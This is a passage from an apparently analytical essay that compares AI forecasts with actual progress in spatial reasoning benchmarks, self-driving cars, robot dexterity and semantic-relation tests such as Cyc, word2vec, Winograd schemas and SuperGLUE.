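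This supports the view that a shortage of suitable training data partly explains the lag. It doesn't refute Moravec, because the trained model still solved only a third of the puzzles. But a task that was hard for evolution can become much easier for machines once someone can generate unlimited practice problems and mark them automatically, as companies already do for mathematics.

Training doesn't always carry over so well. Li and colleagues trained another small model on questions like those in SpaceCast-Bench, and its score on that test rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, above every general model they had tested. But its average on six other spatial tests rose by only 4.6 points, and on MindCube it got slightly worse. Models that other teams had trained specially for spatial tasks scored 25.7% to 29.1% on SpaceCast-Bench, where guessing gives 25.9%. A specialised model's high score on one spatial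 test is therefore weak evidence that it can reason about space in general.

### Equal on one test and behind on another

In the study of 34 visual capabilities, the best general model matched people on two-dimensional spatial reasoning and was less than five points behind them on three-dimensional spatial reasoning. TuringSpace, which came out two months later, shows a gap of 20 points. Both results can be right, because the choice of tasks and the form of the answer affect the scores.

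Answer options are one reason. If a solver knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from n options, its expected score is:

$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

On a test with four options per question, a model that can answer half the questions and guesses the rest scores 62.5% on average. In TuringSpace, where random clicking almost never succeeds, the same model would score about 50%. The options can also give hints, since a model may be able to rule out two of them without understanding the scene.

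Some models can work out an answer but can't express it in the form a test requires, so a test that accepts only one kind of answer will miss some of what they can do. Wang, Yao and colleagues let image-generating models draw their answers to SpatialGen-Bench questions, for example by marking a path, and converted the drawings into the usual format. One model, SenseNova-Vision, could answer both ways. It scored 46.8% in words and 32.7% in drawings, but its drawings were right on 78 of the 255 questions it got wrong in words. Drawing was much better for judging which things were nearer, while words were better for predicting what would happen next.

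Models sometimes match or beat people on tasks that people do poorly. On GST-Bench, people scored only about 41 when estimating how far away something was, and the best model scored 42.0, so it matched them without being good at the task. In *KilometerVision* (2026), which uses videos of long routes, two models beat people at only one task, noticing when a route had returned to a place it had already passed, which people often missed.

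An average score can hide these differences. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reports 71.8% for GPT-6 Astra on its spatial questions, an average that includes 97.6% on height and 27.4% on distance. In *SpatialSkill* (2026), the best model tested on city scenes scored 73.4% on questions that relied on knowledge of the world, against 78.6% for people, but it was 35 points behind people when it had to take another viewpoint. A test with more world-knowledge questions would have put the same model's average closer to the human one.

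## Spatial ability in the physical world: driving, grasping and folding

A wrong answer on a spatial test only lowers the score, but a car or robot has to act on its interpretation of a scene. People who say that AI always arrives later than predicted most often cite forecasts about such machines, especially self-driving cars.

### Desert races and executives' promises

DARPA, which had planned a self-navigating vehicle in the 1980s, held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the course ran for 142 miles through the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered about seven. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007 the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars on a former air force base, and six completed about 60 miles.

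Some people expected much less. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something programmers could hardly reduce to rules. By 2010 Google's test cars were driving in Californian traffic, with an employee ready to take over. Business leaders then became very confident:

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Met by the deadline? |
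|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Partly, by invited riders with an employee at the wheel |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models ready for sale | 2020 | No |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | No |
| Ford, 2016 | A ride service using cars without steering wheels | 2021 | No |
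| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | No |
| General Motors, 2017 | A driverless taxi service in big cities | 2019 | No |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | No |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a larger collection, which includes twenty forecasts by executives. Eighteen of them had deadlines up to the end of 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts all eighteen as failures.

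That is a terrible record, though not eighteen independent mistakes. The executives were caught up in the same boom and probably shared an idea of how fast the technology was improving. They also had investors to attract. Some of the forecasts were plans that a company could drop, as Ford did in 2022 when it closed the self-driving company it had been funding.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a public taxi service with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline.

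### Brooks's own dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions of his own and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in 2020 |
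| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves about 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the rider likes, within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service came close by the end of 2024 |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | No demonstration that satisfies Brooks |
| Robots that carry parcels from a van into a house, in regular use | 2028 | No demonstration that satisfies Brooks |
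| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Not available |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. That is fair for robots in homes, but driverless taxi service, as passengers experience it, arrived earlier than he predicted, by about eight years in San Francisco. Brooks doesn't count this as a miss because Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, and he had meant cars that needed none.

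How often the cars get help therefore matters. In January Brooks wrote that people believed it was every few miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives the state regulator's figures for July to September. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California and made 161,824 stops for remote assistance, about one every 200 miles. Even if all those stops had happened with a passenger aboard, about 96% of rides would have had none. The count may omit help that doesn't require a stop, but the cars seem to drive themselves much more than Brooks thought.

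"No earlier than" forecasts are also relatively easy to get right. Someone who had answered "no earlier than 2100" to every question would have an almost perfect record so far. Brooks took more of a risk when he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks that prediction is in serious danger of failing.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared his fifty-city prediction correct about 18 months early. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026, so it would have needed to expand fivefold in 2027. But *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo was already in 15 cities by late October, with 15 more to come. Brooks will probably still be right, but his prediction is less certain than he made it sound, because Waymo would only need to roughly triple its cities to prove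 him wrong.

### Some cities, or anywhere

Engineers call a car level 4 if it can drive without a human driver under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area and in suitable weather. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. Many arguments about whether self-driving cars "have arrived" happen because one person means level 4 and the other means level 5.

Level 4 driving has arrived and is growing fast. Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023, and the total had passed 270 million by the end of June 2026. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo (2026) put them at over 400,000 in February, and the investment-research firm Sacra at over 500,000 in November.

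Even in this period of success, some forecasts were too high. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated from the growth of 2023 to 2025 and forecast that Waymo would likely reach a million rides a week by early 2026. The actual figure was less than half that.

Robotaxi service areas are still limited. Waymo's area in Nashville covered 50 square miles in September. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October expansion there and in four other cities. In July, Waymo was also preparing to drive without staff in Denver, where a winter of regular service would be a good test of how much the weather still limits the cars.

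In January 2026, Brooks knew of no company that claimed level 5. The original idea of a family car that takes its owner anywhere has not been realised either, and forecasts of large numbers of vehicles were far too high. Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, less than 0.5% of the million that Musk predicted for 2020.

### How often the cars crash

Waymo says that through June 2026 its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 such crashes where people would have had about 1,026. Other counts give very different rates, because they include different events:

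| What counts as a crash | Where the figure comes from | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact, however slight | California's regulator, July to September 2026 | 6.0 |
| Serious enough that a driver would probably report it to the police | IIHS, about 50 million miles | 1.3 |
| Someone is injured | Waymo, 270 million miles | 0.7 |
| Someone is injured, human drivers | Waymo's estimate for the same areas | 3.8 |

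Someone who compared the 6.0 in the top row with the human 3.8 would wrongly conclude that the cars were more dangerous than people.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached the same general conclusion. The human figure is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is harder to know how a careful driver compares with Waymo's cars. Evidence on deaths is also more limited. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would amount to only about three over the distance Waymo's cars have covered.

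### Why it took so long

A self-driving car can seem finished long before it is as safe as a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its areas have one injury-causing crash every 260,000 miles. A car that had one every 50,000 miles would look excellent on any test drive but be about five times as dangerous as the average driver. Proving safety takes even longer. If human drivers have a given type of crash at an average rate of *r* per mile, a self-driving car has to drive about 3/*r* miles without one before its makers can be 95% confident that it is no worse. That is about 790,000 miles for injuries and 250 million for deaths. Executives who extrapolated from a few impressive drives in 2016 had almost no evidence about how often their cars would injure or kill people.

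Each of those events is rare, and they vary widely. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past ramp closure signs. Freeway service resumed at the end of July, but *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reports another halt in November, over construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

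The first fix for such a problem doesn't always work. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) describes the US road-safety regulator's doubts about a 2025 software change. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the change was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fleet had grown, so each car may have made the mistake less often than before, but the mistake hadn't gone away.

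So few companies are left because the business is expensive. General Motors shut its driverless taxi firm, Cruise, in December 2024, after a car had dragged an injured pedestrian and the company had not been fully open about it. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in three months of 2026, on revenue of $372 million. Those figures include other businesses, but a service that loses money can't expand as fast as its technology allows.

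Regulation is a weaker explanation for the original delay. California's approval process has affected when Waymo could enter new areas, but Arizona placed few legal restrictions on driverless cars, and Waymo didn't open its service to the public there until 2020.

Only some of the remaining problems with self-driving cars are spatial. Waymo's cars measure distances directly with laser scanners and use detailed maps, so they avoid many of the depth errors that multimodal models make from pictures. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals. They could locate everything around them, but so many asked staff to confirm what to do that some waited and blocked junctions. Cars also have to work out what a police officer's raised hand or a closed ramp requires them to do.

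Brooks describes a failure that was more clearly spatial. A lorry outside his house was unloading a nine-foot pallet, which stuck out beyond the side of the vehicle. An empty Waymo tried to squeeze past, and he had to walk at it to make it back away. It tried twice more. Brooks thinks it had not seen the delivery driver, and that any human driver would have turned round after realising that the lorry was going to leave uphill. Even this failure was only partly spatial, because the car misjudged what the people would do next as well as the space the load took up.

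### Why hands are harder

A car succeeds mainly by not touching things, while a robot hand has to touch them in the right way. Suppose a gripper holds a cup of mass *m* between two fingers, each pressing with force *N*. If μ measures the friction between finger and cup, the cup stays up only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where *g* is the strength of gravity. A 300-gram paper cup with μ = 0.5 needs about 3 newtons from each finger. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs over 7. If the paper buckles at 5 newtons, a grip that worked on the dry cup will drop the wet one, and squeezing harder will crush it. A camera may not show the difference. A person feels the cup begin to slip and puts a hand underneath.

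Soft objects add another difficulty because it takes far more numbers to describe their position and shape. A brick's position and angle take six numbers, but even a coarse model of a shirt, with a grid of 30 by 30 points, takes 2,700, three for each point. Folds may also hide most of the shirt.

Robots have also had little to learn from, since hardly anything on the web records which forces a hand applied. Most current robot models learn in roughly this way:

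1. Developers start with a multimodal model that can already recognise objects and follow instructions.
2. People operate robot arms remotely, or use hand-held grippers, while cameras and sensors record the scene and each movement.
3. The model learns to predict the next second or so of movement from the images and an instruction such as "fold the towel".
4. The robot practises, and the developers train the model further on its successes and on people's corrections.

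A model that only copies human examples tends to fail because small errors accumulate. If the gripper drifts a centimetre from where the human held the cloth, the cloth falls differently, and the model soon faces a situation that none of its examples covered. Practice and corrections help it recover.

The shortage of data for training robots is easing quickly. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence trained its first general model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, roughly as long as a child has been awake by the age of two and a half. A year later, another company, Generalist AI, had 270,000 hours. Brooks doubts that more data will be enough, because he thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind and ignoring forces. He predicts that robots' dexterity in practical use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has decades of experience, but he also runs a company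 that sells a different kind of robot.

So far, progress has been closer to his expectations than to the industry's. In 2014 an expert told Hanson that grasping had come less than 1% of the way to human level in the previous twenty years. Brooks reports great progress since 2018 in suction cups that pick goods from jumbled piles, but very slow progress in jointed hands. Suction avoids much of the problem because the cup moulds to the object, so there is no need to plan where each finger goes.

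### Laundry and LEGO

To meet the 2016 survey's standard for laundry, a robot had to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical employee of a clothes shop. Published results show rapid improvement. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley folded 50 out of 50 towels, taking about 25 minutes for each. In 2022 a system called SpeedFolding folded crumpled garments with a 93% success rate, in under two minutes on average. If a shop employee takes 20 seconds to fold a shirt, SpeedFolding still takes up to six times as long.

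Newer robots handle more variety. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence showed one folding unfamiliar laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without a break. In early 2026 Weave Robotics began selling a laundry-folding machine for homes. It takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load and, like Waymo's cars, gets help from remote staff when it has trouble.

These machines are useful, but none of these results shows one matching the speed and quality of a shop employee, so the milestone still looks unmet. Progress here has clearly been slower than expected. Levermore lists the researchers' median answers for laundry as a 50% chance by early 2022 (within 5.5 years) and a 90% chance by mid-2026 (within ten).

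The LEGO task required a robot to assemble any set from its pieces and instructions, without specialised hardware. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had two robot arms build models designed by an AI system, but the bricks were simple and the arms used tools made for holding them. Generalist AI showed a robot that looked at a small structure and built a copy. Neither comes close to assembling a set with a thousand pieces, some of them tiny or flexible. If a robot placed each piece correctly 99.9% of the time and couldn't detect its mistakes, it would finish only 37% of such sets without an error (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

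This milestone also seems unmet, but the researchers gave it only a 50% chance of being met by mid-2026 and a 90% chance by 2031. Missing it by a few months is almost no evidence about whether they were too optimistic.

Videos are poor evidence for either milestone. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes, and the company can publish only that take. A fair test would use clothes the robot had never handled, count every failure, time the work and rule out remote control. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that whenever humanoid robots handled objects in front of a live audience, a person was operating them. He also mentions an easily checked forecast from a chief executive that humanoids will be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030.

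Remote control helps show what is holding robots back. If a person can fold a shirt through a robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough for that task, and the robot lacks the ability to interpret the scene and choose its movements. Much of that ability is spatial. But people usually work more slowly through a robot than with their own hands, partly because they can't feel the cloth, so better spatial reasoning alone would not make the robot as fast as a shop employee.

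## Semantic relations: how meanings are linked

The web is full of text about how things relate to one another, whereas robots have few records of what hands do. Researchers still spent decades trying to enter knowledge of these relations by hand, and machines improved slowly at semantic relations until about 2018. Since then, they have quickly passed several tests that looked out of reach when researchers designed them. People now argue mostly about what the scores prove.

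### Networks that people build by hand

Researchers at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985, and it now has about 117,000 sets of synonyms. A program can follow the links between these sets to check whether a dog is an animal. It starts at "dog" and moves up through "canine", "carnivore", "placental mammal", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "chordate" to "animal". Every step is a kind-of link, so the answer is yes. The program can also find that "hot" and "cold" are opposites, because someone entered that link.

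A program can get from such a network only what people have put into it. WordNet has no links that would let a program work out that a dog won't fit in a matchbox, or that someone whose dog has died is probably sad. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply this kind of common sense.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, show how much knowledge a simple text can require. Their example is "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader sees at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. For a program to reach the same conclusion, someone has to enter facts such as these:

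- people react to an event only if they are alive and have seen it or heard of it;
- nobody can be in two places at once;
- news about famous people spreads widely, especially to their friends and enemies.

The team then asked why anyone would have told Wellington, and ended up entering a tree of human goals, including curiosity and the wish to seem important.

Even a short sentence could express any of several relations. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings of the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, and each meaning needed its own kind of link. The wings might be small compared with those of other water birds, for example, or compared with the rest of a grebe's body.

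### Lenat's dates for Cyc

The 1985 plan covered about ten years. A one-volume encyclopedia has around 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and the team assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day, for a total of about 150 person-years. They also expected the work to get easier. Each new article needed dozens of new common-sense entries at first, but they guessed that this would fall to one entry for every ten articles.

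In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) expected Cyc to grow from about half a million entries to about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he thought, it would become cost-effective to let Cyc learn mostly on its own, including from online texts. He jokingly gave the exact date as 1 September 1994.

The forecast failed, and the estimates of the remaining work kept growing:

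| Date | Lenat's expectation or report |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Build a large store of facts and common sense in about ten years |
| 1989 | 50 million entries, and mostly independent learning, by about the end of 1994 |
| 1990 | The project might finish within five years |
| 1994 | Another 20 to 40 million things to enter over the next decade |
| 1995 | About a million rules and facts entered by hand so far |

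The 1990 row comes from Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, and the 1994 row from WIRED's interview *CYC-O*. The interviewer asked why the number of rules Lenat thought necessary had risen from one million to four million. Lenat answered, "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." He also said that by 1997 Cyc would recognise a remark about following a ball of yarn into a labyrinth as a reference to Theseus and the Minotaur. The last row is from Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, which puts the effort by then at a hundred person-years. Lenat may not have counted "entries" in 1989 in the same way as rules and facts in 1995, but a million is so far below 50 million that a difference in counting would hardly matter.

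According to Liu's *Cyc*, the Cyc project took 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million to reach 30 million rules. In 2016 a company began selling products based on it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project on insider trading in which Cyc found from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc could infer that people who sit together know each other, so it flagged a possible case. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, offers it to businesses for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains.

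Liu calls Cyc a failure and finds no evidence that it became generally intelligent. That is a fair verdict on whether Cyc met its original goal, though a bank may still value a program that can show each step of its reasoning.

Lenat was also wrong to think that machines would need a large store of common sense before they could acquire knowledge automatically. He considered the lack of one the main obstacle, but about 25 years after his deadline, language models learned from online texts without a hand-built store.

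### Words as positions

Instead of entering links, researchers can let a program learn from how people use words. The program gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, and words that appear in similar company end up close together. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the first number is high for words that often appear near "leash" and "bark", and the second is high for words that often appear near "newborn" and "tiny":

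| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) |
| kitten | (1, 4) |
| dog | (5, 1) |
| puppy | (5, 4) |

To solve "cat is to kitten as dog is to what?", the program takes the step from "cat" to "kitten" and makes the same step from "dog":

$$(1,4) - (1,1) + (5,1) = (5,4)$$

The result is "puppy", although nobody entered a link meaning "young of". Google's word2vec made this kind of arithmetic famous in 2013.

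Real vectors rarely fit so neatly, so the program chooses the word nearest to the result. Programmers usually stop it from choosing any of the three words in the question, which can make the arithmetic seem to capture a relation better than it does. If "kitten" were at (1, 2), for example, the result would be (5, 2), which is closer to "dog" than to "puppy", but the program could still answer "puppy" because "dog" is excluded.

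Opposites cause a more serious problem, because people use them in the same places. Both "hot" and "cold" describe water and weather. Suppose a program counts how often three words appear near each of those:

| Word | Near "water" | Near "weather" |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 80 | 60 |
| cold | 70 | 70 |
| scorching | 10 | 40 |

Programs often compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

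$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}\,\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}}$$

The result is 0.99 for "hot" and "cold" and 0.78 for "hot" and "scorching", so the program would rank "cold" as the better match for "hot". This does little harm in a search for articles about temperature, but it could be dangerous in a program that has to distinguish "increase the dose" from "decrease the dose". Some researchers combined the two approaches by taking pairs of opposites from WordNet and moving their vectors apart.

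### Meaning that depends on the sentence

A fixed vector also gives "bank" the same position in "bank loan" and "muddy bank". A language model starts with a fixed vector, then adjusts it layer by layer using the other words in the text. In a much simplified example with two-number vectors, the first number stands for money and the second for rivers. "Bank" starts at (2, 2), "loan" is at (4, 0) and "muddy" is at (0, 4). Averaging "bank" with its neighbour gives (3, 1) in "bank loan" and (1, 3) in "muddy bank".

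Training also pushes the model to distinguish opposites. After "The soup was too hot, so she", the next words are likely to be about letting the soup cool. After "The soup was too cold, so she", they are more likely to be about reheating it. A model that treated "hot" and "cold" as interchangeable would make worse predictions.

Researchers cannot simply look up which relations a language model has learned, as they can in WordNet. They mostly have to infer them from the model's answers to tests.

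### Fifteen years on the SAT analogies

The SAT, an American college entrance exam, used to include analogy questions. In *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis*, Peter Turney gives the example of "mason" and "stone". Students had to pick which of five other pairs had the most similar relation. The answer is "carpenter" and "wood", because a carpenter shapes wood as a mason shapes stone. "Teacher" and "chalk" is wrong because a teacher only uses chalk.

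Turney's program searched a large collection of text for phrases containing both words of a pair, then compared the patterns for different pairs. *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* reports that the program got 210 of 374 questions right and skipped four. With credit for guessing on those four, it scored 56.4%, compared with 20% for guessing on every question. Turney gave the average college applicant's score as about 57%.

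So a program roughly matched the average applicant in 2005, the year the SAT dropped analogies. But the applicants' 57% is an estimate, because nobody had given them the same 374 questions. *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations* explains that the figure came from average scores on the whole verbal part of the SAT in 2002, on the assumption that analogies were about as hard as the other questions. If analogies were a little harder, the applicants' real average was lower. According to *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, the program scored 61.1% on the 190 questions from official exams and 51.1% on the rest, so it may have done better than the average applicant on the real SAT.

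Progress then slowed. Five years later, Tsatsaronis, Varlamis and Vazirgiannis (2010), in *Text Relatedness Based on a Word Thesaurus*, reported that no program had yet beaten the average applicant. GPT-3 clearly did so in 2020, scoring 65.2% after seeing a few examples, a gain of nine points in fifteen years. In 2012, in the middle of this slow period, when there was little in the scores to suggest the later improvement, Melanie Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human level.

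### A trophy and a suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on pronouns, which he named after Terry Winograd. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *large*.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *small*.

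The solver sees one of the two sentences and has to decide what "it" refers to. To fit, a thing has to be smaller than the space inside its container, so "it" must be the trophy in the first sentence, where "it" is too large, and the suitcase in the second, where "it" is too small. The grammar is the same in both, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" will be right for one and wrong for the other.

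Levesque tried to exclude other shortcuts. He ruled out a sentence in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) has two co-authors who helped Levesque develop the test. They recall that it seemed far beyond the technology of the time. They also believed that a system with the knowledge to pass would know much more. They gave no date for when a machine would pass.

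Some of their colleagues had doubts about the test. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who studies analogy, wrote to Ernest Davis that people would find clever brute-force methods that solved it without any understanding of language. Ed Hovy thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could work out how to solve it. A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, built the first system that did much better than chance.

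For years the test looked as hard as its designers had hoped. The only contest, held in 2016, had six entries. The organisers used 60 ordinary pronoun questions, from sources such as children's books, as a qualifying round for the real schemas. The best entry scored 58%, which random guessing on 60 two-choice questions would match or beat about one time in eight. Most of the other entries relied on hand-entered knowledge that covered only the published examples.

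| Date | Best score | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | The contest's 60 ordinary pronoun questions |
| 2018 | 63.7% | Winograd schemas |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | Winograd schemas |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | Winograd schemas |

According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the schemas scored 57.1% in 2018. Kocijan and colleagues report that Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le reached 63.7% in the same year, and that people score around 95%. In 2018, eight years after Levesque's proposal, machines were therefore still closer to guessing than to human accuracy. By the end of 2019, they were close to human accuracy. The improvement came from language models that researchers had trained on large amounts of text and, in some cases, trained further on questions of this kind.

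### How much of that was shortcuts?

Despite Levesque's rules, a program can solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences, or 13.6%, with simple word associations. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often repair roofs but rarely trees, so the program can answer without working out what happened. But a system that got all 37 right this way would still have needed about 89% on the other 236 to reach 90.1%, so these sentences explain only a little of the result.

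Kocijan and colleagues also cite work by Yanai Elazar and others, who blamed easy scoring, flaws in the sentences and knowledge leaking from the training data. The scoring was easy because each sentence counted separately, so a system that always chose the trophy would get half the marks. It would get none if it had to get both sentences of a pair right. When Elazar's team corrected for all these problems, the scores of existing models fell significantly.

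Contamination is hard to rule out, because the sentences have been online since about 2011 and the trophy example appears in hundreds of articles. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 that would make a much fairer test, but he had still not published them in 2022.

The best-known harder version is WinoGrande, which has about 44,000 questions. Paid workers wrote them, and a program removed those whose answers could be guessed from word patterns. People scored 94%, while the language model that had reached 90.1% on Levesque's sentences scored 79.1%, which suggests that shortcuts had helped it on Levesque's. However, Kocijan and colleagues point out that WinoGrande questions often break Levesque's rules, so some of the gap may come from badly written questions. Within about two years, models came close to people on WinoGrande too.

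Other versions change the task. Some ask for an explanation, and models that chose the right noun often couldn't give or even recognise the right reason. Winoground asks the solver to match pictures with captions, such as one describing a lightbulb surrounding plants and another describing plants surrounding a lightbulb. Both captions contain the same words, so knowing which things usually appear together doesn't help.

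Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the doubters were right and that passing the test doesn't show common sense. That seems fair for the models of 2019. But Hofstadter expected a clever trick that worked only on pronouns, whereas the method that passed the test also improved translation, question answering and much else.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in April 2018, combined nine tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. One of the nine reused Winograd sentences, and at first even good models did no better on it than if they had always given the most common answer. By June 2019 a model had reached 89.0% on it. That month, about 14 months after GLUE's release, models passed the human baseline for GLUE as a whole.

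The designers had already released SuperGLUE, with harder tasks, in May 2019. Models from Google and Microsoft passed its rough human baseline 20 months later.

| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | Passed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 months |

Microsoft's model averaged 90.3 on SuperGLUE but still scored below people on the tasks that matter most for semantic relations: judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (77.5 against 80.0) and Winograd sentences (95.9 against 100). The average hid these gaps because the model did much better on questions about the content of a passage.

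Neither benchmark came with a dated forecast, so the speed of progress on them can't show that anyone in particular was wrong. But researchers designed SuperGLUE because GLUE had become too easy so soon, and SuperGLUE lasted only six months longer than GLUE.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Language models also began to do well on analogies that should have been new to them. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In one kind of problem, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. The answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place forward. Some problems applied a change in letters to word meanings, so if "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types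 of letter problem, and the researchers concluded that it could reason by analogy without any training on the task.

Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar problems in its training data. Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) with problems that used a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters, and the models did worse on them. For example, if the new alphabet begins r, c, x, h, p, w, k and "r c x h" becomes "r c x p", then "c x h p" should become "c x h w". A solver relying on the normal alphabet might answer "c x h q".

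In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger test on people and three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters reordered, and others made of symbols. On simple problems, people still did well with these alphabets, but the models did much worse than with the normal one. On complicated problems, both people and models did badly even with the normal alphabet. The researchers argued that a solver that robustly grasps an abstract rule should be able to apply it to unfamiliar material.

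They found that the models had similar weaknesses on two other kinds of problem. In number grids with one entry missing, the models did much worse when the gap was not in the bottom right corner, but replacing the digits with symbols made little difference. In problems about analogous stories, the order of the options affected the models' answers but not people's. Rewording the stories also seemed to affect the models more than people.

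In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) blamed difficulty with counting instead. Using a shuffled alphabet requires keeping track of each letter's position, and researchers already knew that language models were bad at counting. So Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to find the letters' positions, and it then did about as well as people. When GPT-4 was wrong, 46% of its errors still followed a valid but different rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

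Both sides have a point. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, so the models understood the basic idea. But naming one letter is easier than keeping track of five, and a person who fails a long sum in their head may still understand addition. The experiment with code is good evidence that trouble with counting caused many of the failures. However, it used only 60 problems at each step size, so it could easily have missed a ten-point difference between GPT-4 and people. Trouble with counting also can't explain why the order of the options mattered in the stories.

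### What newer models can do

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models the kind of shuffled-alphabet problems that Webb's team had used. The models solved this share of them:

| Solver | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
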